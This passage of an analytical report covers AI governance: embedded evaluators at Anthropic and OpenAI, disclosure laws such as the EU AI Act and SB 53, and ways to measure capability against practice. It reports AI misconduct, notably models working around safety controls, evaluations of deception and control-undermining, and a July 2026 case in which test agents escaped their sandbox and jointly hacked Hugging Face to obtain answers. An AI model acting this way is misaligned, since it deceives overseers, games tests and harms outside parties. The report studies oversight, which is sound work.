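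A lack of knowledge is the other main obstacle. More than 120 papers in the review found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the expertise for it. In one paper, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then picked some to justify their model. In another, a team tried to remove bias by deleting the data on people's sex, which often fails because other data can reveal a person's sex. Even so, both teams could have truthfully reported that they had taken steps to address fairness.

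Better paperwork won't help if staff think it doesn't apply to their work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an effort to improve the responsible AI (RAI) templates and checklists at one technology organisation. After sitting in on team meetings during 2023, the researchers concluded that practitioners' disconnection from the process and resistance to it were the more urgent problem. They warn against generalising from a single organisation, though they had heard similar stories elsewhere.

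Managers and staff give different accounts of what holds back responsible AI practice. In the McKinsey survey, 59% of respondents blamed gaps in knowledge and training, and only 14% blamed a lack of executive support. In the review by Deng and colleagues, nearly all the papers mentioned a lack of organisational support. Both obstacles are probably real, but executives and the people who report to them are unlikely to blame executives.

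### Policies first, practice later

An optimist could reply that organisations normally change by writing rules before they follow them, so a period in which policy is ahead of practice may be a sign of progress.

Deng and colleagues provide the best support for this view. In studies from before about 2022, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness, and those who did often improvised after a public scandal. Since 2023, studies have described established testing procedures, specialist jobs and regular use of toolkits that practitioners hadn't heard of before. Documentation used to depend on volunteers, but some companies now count it in performance reviews.

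Policies can help bring such changes about. Several studies quote practitioners who first took responsible AI seriously when their employer introduced a policy. Staff also cite rules and upcoming laws when they ask for funding, because this is easier than arguing from ethics alone. An ethics specialist might insist on doing the job even if the company hired them only for appearances.

However, the review mostly compares different people at different companies. Later studies may describe better practice partly because researchers could by then interview specialists, who work where practice is most advanced. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and all nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing, though they report many failures as well as successes.

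The McKinsey survey partly supports the optimistic view that practice follows policy. As policies spread, the share of organisations mitigating inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%, and the share mitigating cybersecurity risks rose from 53% to 61%. But the shares working on fairness, explainability and privacy all fell. Practice seems to follow policy where a failure would harm the company itself, with much less sign of this elsewhere.

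A better test would follow the same organisations for several years. The AI Company Data Initiative could do this, since its organisers plan to continue beyond the pilot year covered in its 2026 report. If practice follows policy, many companies that had a strategy but no model register should have created one within a few years. Researchers would need to ask companies directly about unpublished registers.

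## Outside evaluators and what they may report

Outsiders can check information that a company never publishes, provided the company shows it to a few of them. Shareholders don't see a company's invoices, for example, but an auditor does and tells them whether the accounts are fair. An AI developer can similarly let an evaluator read its training records and tell the public whether they support the developer's claims. How much the public can rely on that report depends on what the evaluator could see, what the developer lets them publish and how independent they are.

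### Five levels of access

Anthropic reported in its September system card that its model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Whether an outsider can check a figure like this depends on their access.

An ordinary customer has almost no chance of finding out how often a model misbehaves. They may see it happen a few times, but a few examples don't show the rate across millions of completions.

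Academics with research accounts, which offer free credits or looser limits, can run the same test thousands of times and estimate a rate. But that rate applies to their own tasks, while Anthropic's figure comes from logs they can't see.

When outsiders test a model before release, the developer can still fix it or hold it back. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Before GPT-5 was released, outside teams examined its ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people and attack computer systems.

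These tests can reveal a dangerous ability in time, but they miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, so a test of the final version comes too late to catch some of the worst risks. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if developers accept the paper's argument.

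An evaluator with access to internal records can compare a published claim with the evidence behind it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, answered questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended this kind of review to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also gave METR access to their most capable internal models. With this access, METR could ask Anthropic for the logs behind the 0.01%, but it would find it much harder to learn about a log that Anthropic did not mention.

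Embedded assessors work inside the company and talk to its staff, so they can investigate for themselves. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that these assessors can examine risks that depend on internal systems, with stronger security than if the company sent its files elsewhere. It recommends that assessors start with how developers monitor their internal AI agents, what they permit those agents to do, and whether their models are aligned.

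Even an embedded assessor may not be able to interpret the evidence. For example, an assessor could confirm that the 0.01% figure matches the logs and still not know whether it is low enough. For this reason, Cotra considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun work with "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings.

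The table compares the main terms. Those for OpenAI come partly from its agreement with Transluce, which published its conditions in unusual detail.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more |
| Scope | First assessment: how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | An agreed subject for each assessor |
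| Right to publish | METR publishes its results | Assessors publish their own findings, but Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Predefined categories of sensitive information; Anthropic decides what falls within them | Confidential information, including intellectual property |
| Delay | First report came out a week after the work ended | OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication |
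| Veto | Anthropic says it has none over findings | Transluce has editorial control, subject to the limits above |
| Payment | None to METR, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | None to Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and workspace |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff at Anthropic can use the company's internal tools. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

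Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the programme does not meet Altman's promise, though he welcomed it and approved of the organisations OpenAI had chosen. He seems right on both counts. Transluce has six weeks to review selected tests of whether models deceive, manipulate or cheat. This is useful work, but it gives Transluce a much narrower view of the company than an employee has.

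The other assessments at OpenAI also cover important subjects. METR will look for bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work, which differs from reporting to the public.

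The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because the public has almost no other way to learn about these models, unlike released ones. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving OpenAI's engineers, it could tell OpenAI and the board committee that oversees safety, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public.

Apollo faces a different restriction. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand that Apollo redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

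Some delay in publishing findings is reasonable. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers routinely allow this time because publishing a flaw early helps attackers. The argument is much weaker for a finding about a company's conduct, such as that it skipped a test.

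### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its first findings under the new arrangement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI development at the company. Faster progress would leave less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff were at Anthropic for eleven weeks and did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

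METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

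Readers can't weigh most of the remaining evidence. METR was free to give its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know that much of the case is missing. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert's reading would help.

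METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

That review drew on a private version of the Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the public and private versions described the speed-up. The public version described a significant speed-up that had not yet reached a factor of two, while the private one put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

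Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false. But it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. METR could point this out only because it had access to the private version.

OpenAI's new assessors have not reported yet. Transluce's six-week pilot began in early December, so a report on the full pilot can't appear before mid-January. Apollo plans two reports.

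### Government testing

Governments also test models, and they don't depend on a developer's fees. They can combine test results with intelligence about real attackers, which a company or nonprofit may never see. Government institutes can also check details too dangerous to publish, a role the STREAM standard already suggests for them.

Readers need to know the conditions under which outside evaluators tested a model. If the evaluators switched off its safeguards, for example, the result shows what the model can do, but not what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

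A government test of a model covers only part of what an embedded assessor could examine. It does not cover how the developer uses the model internally or whether the developer's staff follow its policies.

### Protection for researchers and whistleblowers

Researchers without an agreement take more of a risk. To find out whether a model will produce harmful material, they usually have to ask it for some, which may break the developer's terms of use. The developer could then close their accounts or sue them.

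*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and report flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Researchers need both, because either a lawsuit or a closed account can end a project.

Programmes that pay people to find flaws don't always fill this gap. For example, a programme may cover conventional security flaws but not research on bias.

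Employees need protection too, because they may know things that outsiders don't think to ask about. A whistleblowing policy should forbid retaliation and specify whom staff can tell. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 index found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven developers it graded that had published its full policy. It did so after reports in 2024 that departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

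A published policy doesn't prove that staff can safely speak up, as Meta's attempt to silence a former director shows. Embedded assessors could help by giving employees someone outside management to talk to. But at OpenAI, the rule that the company must confirm what employees say could discourage them from raising anything they can't prove with documents.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that many people question whether evaluators are independent. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR and Transluce meet at least part of that standard by refusing payment for these evaluations, though both use computing resources that the developer provides.

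Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also chosen as an embedded evaluator, is a harder case because it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic is paying Accenture even though Anthropic admits that pooled or government funding would be better.

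An evaluator that refuses payment can still have other ties to the companies it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, and argues that a financial auditor with similar ties would have to step aside. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

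METR's November findings partly answer the first criticism. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, criticised the company's public wording and disclosed the extent of the redactions, which a captive evaluator would probably not have done. The criticism about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal authority, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

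A company can also affect an evaluation's result without interfering with the report, by limiting who does the evaluation and what they can access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, but readers still won't know what Transluce would have found with that access.

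Several proposals would leave less up to the developer. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would have evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. For example, finding one unmonitored agent would disprove a developer's claim that its monitors cover every internal use of a model. This approach partly answers Cotra's objection, because evaluators can check such a claim before anyone knows how to measure the total risk.

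*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a system closer to financial auditing. Auditors would get secure access to confidential information, check the developer's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with agreed standards. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

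A reader could then tell how much scrutiny the word "audited" meant. At present, Transluce's six weeks with selected records and METR's broader access at Anthropic are both called embedded assessment. But the levels alone would not settle who pays. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Until a government requires such access, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can decline to invite the evaluator back.

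## Laws that require disclosure

Disclosure laws are mandatory, whereas a developer can decline to invite an evaluator back. By December 2026 the European Union and California had disclosure laws in force for AI developers, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws require developers to publish some information that they might otherwise keep private, but much of the detail goes only to officials.

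| Law | Who is covered | When it applies | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (rules on general-purpose models) | Companies that offer such a model in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
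| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians, whatever their size | Since 1 January 2026 | None stated in the law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds as SB 53 | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

### The EU's rules

The AI Act's term for foundation models is "general-purpose AI models". A company that offers one in the EU has four duties, wherever it is based:

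- Keep technical documentation, including the training compute and energy use, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities if they ask.
- Tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used in training.

Developers have to publish only the summary. Under the European Commission's template, they list the main datasets and, for content scraped from the web, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. A novelist could therefore learn that a developer had scraped a site known for pirated books, but not whether it had taken her books. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk".

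The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then test the model for dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They have to publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act's duties still apply to both.

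For the first year, the AI Office could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order corrections, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so some older models still legally have no public summary.

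The EU also delayed part of the Act in 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, now start in December 2027, and the rules on high-risk AI built into regulated products start in August 2028. The delay does not affect the duties on general-purpose models.

### California's two laws

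SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, deals with catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful supervision, or a model evading control. A biased hiring tool is outside the law's scope.

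Developers with revenue of $500 million or less must publish seven basic facts about a model when they release it above the compute threshold, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough.

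Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state's public records law does not cover these reports, so journalists can't use it to obtain them. From January 2027 the public will get a yearly report of anonymised, combined information.

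SB 53's biggest change is that it makes a developer's own framework enforceable. *Introducing SB53.info*, a guide written before the bill passed, pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta already had policies that met many of the bill's requirements, but nobody could make them follow those policies. California's attorney general can now sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about following it.

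The penalties are small for the largest companies. A $1 million penalty would equal about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. A lawsuit could still hurt a company's reputation or reveal internal documents.

According to Goodwin (2026), California's AB 2013 requires developers of any generative AI system made available since January 2022 to post a high-level summary of its training data on their websites. The summary must cover 12 categories of information, including the sources or owners of the data, whether it contains personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair business practices to enforce it.

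### New York's delayed law

New York's RAISE Act became much more like SB 53 between its passage in June 2025 and its final version in March 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

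New York's Act still differs from California's law in requiring developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days. It also lets the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This power could matter more than the wording of the Act, because the department could ask for specific facts where the Act requires only a description.

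### Attempts to override state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

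Members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Overriding state laws could therefore make regulation stricter or weaker, depending on what replaced them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

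### What the public gets to see

Developers often withhold information about training data, compute, risk tests, incidents and energy use. The table shows who receives it under each law.

| Information | EU | California | New York, from 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Public summary; more detail for authorities on request | Public summary | Not required |
| Training compute | Authorities, on request | Not required | Not required |
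| Risk tests | AI Office, for the most powerful models; public summary where necessary | Public summary; risks from internal use go to the state | Public summary |
| Serious incidents | Authorities | State, with an anonymised yearly report | State |
| Energy use | Authorities, on request | Not required | Not required |

Ritchie and her co-authors call for companies to publish their compute, but no law in the table requires companies to publish figures for compute or energy. An EU official can ask OpenAI how much electricity it used to train a model, for example, but a climate researcher can't look it up.

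Compute also determines which models the California and New York laws cover. California's SB 53 counts the operations used in the first training run and all later stages. If Kaplan's figure for Claude models also includes the later stages, as it reportedly does, most Claude models released in 2026 were not "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic would not have had to publish a risk summary when it released them or report incidents involving them.

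Anthropic published long system cards anyway, but a less forthcoming developer might not. An outsider couldn't easily dispute whether a model is covered, because only the developer knows how much compute it used. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models. California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition, and must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

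### The first year of compliance

Large developers have mostly produced the documents that SB 53 requires, which is unsurprising since most already had a framework. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This is legal, but California may not be able to enforce a promise in the better-known policy.

xAI may have missed a transparency report for Grok 4.20, the 2026 model with no formal card in Ask Sage's list. If that was a new or substantially modified frontier model, xAI had to publish at least a short report when it released the model. It could have done so somewhere the vendor didn't look, and outsiders don't know whether the model was above the compute threshold.

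In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities "high", and the company's framework seemed to require extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied.

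OpenAI's reading may be what the company originally meant. But when a law requires a company to follow its own rules, the company benefits from writing ambiguous ones. A court could decide which reading was reasonable, but only if the attorney general sued.

The most serious test of incident reporting came in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test.

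A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under California's SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. It is hard to say whether a test of hacking counts as one designed to elicit an escape. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" that the attack was reportable under California's, New York's or Illinois's law.

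The public learned the details of the attack from OpenAI and outside investigators. If SB 53 had covered the attack, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state, but the report would have been confidential. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argues that the governor should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

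OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but a month after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity. The request may be sincere, but OpenAI can afford these expensive measures more easily than a smaller competitor can.

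**Training data.** Some unusually open projects have published training data summaries that meet the EU's standard, but this is weak evidence about the largest companies. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply with California's AB 2013. CAIDP supports the law and cited the companies' cooperation to argue against xAI, which had sued to overturn it.

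xAI argued that the law was an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) points out that this did not end the case. xAI appealed, and CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule by the end of the year.

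Neither the EU's AI Office nor California's attorney general appears to have publicly penalised a developer under these laws by early December 2026. The AI Office had held that power for only four months. The European Commission is investigating X over sexual images made with Grok, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the case falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

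### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must test the tool each year for bias by race and sex. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

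The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8, which is a common rule-of-thumb minimum in American discrimination cases. Local Law 144 requires an employer whose tool scores 0.5 to publish that figure, but not to stop using the tool.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

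The study couldn't determine whether the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision, and the employer decides whether its own tool does. For example, a company that ranks applicants by computer but has a recruiter glance at each one might conclude that the recruiter makes the decision. An employer with no posted audit might be breaking the law, using a tool it considers exempt, or not using one at all. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

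Employers' discretion to decide whether the law applied to them may also have skewed the published audit results. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had more reason to decide that the law didn't apply.

The city did little to find violations. According to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the city agency responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the right agency.

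A system based on complaints was unlikely to work here because applicants who don't receive a notice usually don't know that software rejected them. Employers that give no notice are therefore the least likely to attract a complaint.

SB 53 has some of the same weaknesses. Only developers know whether their models are above the compute threshold, just as only employers know how they use their hiring tools. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

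But California can spot a missing framework much more easily than New York City can spot noncompliance with its hiring law. New York City has a huge number of employers, while only a few companies train frontier models, and officials could check all of their websites in an afternoon. The hiring law's record is more worrying for duties that depend on events inside a company, such as following a framework or reporting an incident.

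### Objections to mandatory disclosure

xAI argued in court that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). A complete list of datasets, with the proportions of each, might indeed help a competitor. But the law asks for a high-level summary, and a developer can describe its sources without giving away how it combined or filtered them. SB 53 goes further in protecting secrets. A company can redact trade secrets and security details from its published documents if it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years. An honest company loses little under this rule, and readers at least learn that something is missing.

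SB 53 puts little burden on small firms, since a developer below the revenue threshold needs to publish only basic facts about a model that was very expensive to train. But AB 2013 has no exemption for small companies, so a start-up that substantially modifies an existing model may have to document data it has never seen. It would make sense to let such a company refer readers to the original developer's summary and describe only the data it added.

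The most convincing objection to these laws is that companies will publish boilerplate. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how a developer "approaches" ten subjects, including its risk thresholds and use of outside evaluators, but does not specify what the approach should be. A developer could satisfy much of this requirement with generalities. The law may even encourage vagueness, because a company can now be sued for breaking a precise promise.

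The lack of detail was partly a deliberate compromise. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (2026) similarly argues that SB 53 should generate evidence for later laws. It also accepts that California needs better ways to assess companies' claims and more information about serious incidents.

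These objections have to be weighed against what companies do when disclosure is voluntary. In 2025, for example, AI21 Labs and OpenAI each withheld facts that they had disclosed a year earlier. A legal duty to publish those facts would have prevented this, even if the rest of a company's report was boilerplate.

That argument supports laws that require specific facts more than it supports the laws now in force. If a law required developers to publish the compute and energy used to train each model, they could not easily comply with generalities. SB 53 does keep large developers from quietly weakening the frameworks they publish under it, because they must explain the reason for any material change within 30 days.

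Facts that a company could misstate also need checking. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that resembles California's SB 53 but adds mandatory independent audits for large frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates, though the firm presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California. The audits matter more because an auditor could look at the training records and establish whether a model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or whether a developer had applied the safeguards its framework required. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the public had only OpenAI's own judgement that the model could not work autonomously for long.

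## How the lag between practice and capability can be measured

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a record for this measure of general ability, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The average company scored 40.69 out of 100 in the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index. The difference between these scores doesn't measure the lag, because one index measures ability and the other measures disclosure.

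Practice and capability have no common unit, so they can only be compared indirectly. There are four usable ways to do this.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth gap | (capability now ÷ capability in base year) − (practice now ÷ practice in base year) | Has capability grown faster than practice? |
| Delay | date of the safeguard or document − date of the capability event | How long did people go without it? |
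| Coverage rate | published results ÷ (models × tests) | How much of what developers could report did they report? |
| Shortfall | practice that a capability requires − practice in place | Is current practice enough? |

### Three measures of capability

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of the software tasks that models can do. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks, six times per task, and fits a curve:

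log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

Here a reflects the model's ability, and b is how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve crosses 50% where log₂(human time) equals a/b. METR calls that human time the model's 50% time horizon.

GPT-5's horizon was originally estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks of about that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

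The horizon has grown quickly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4, and AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

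The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its ability (C) and the benchmark's difficulty (D):

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty should score 73%. With this method, researchers can compare models that never took the same test.

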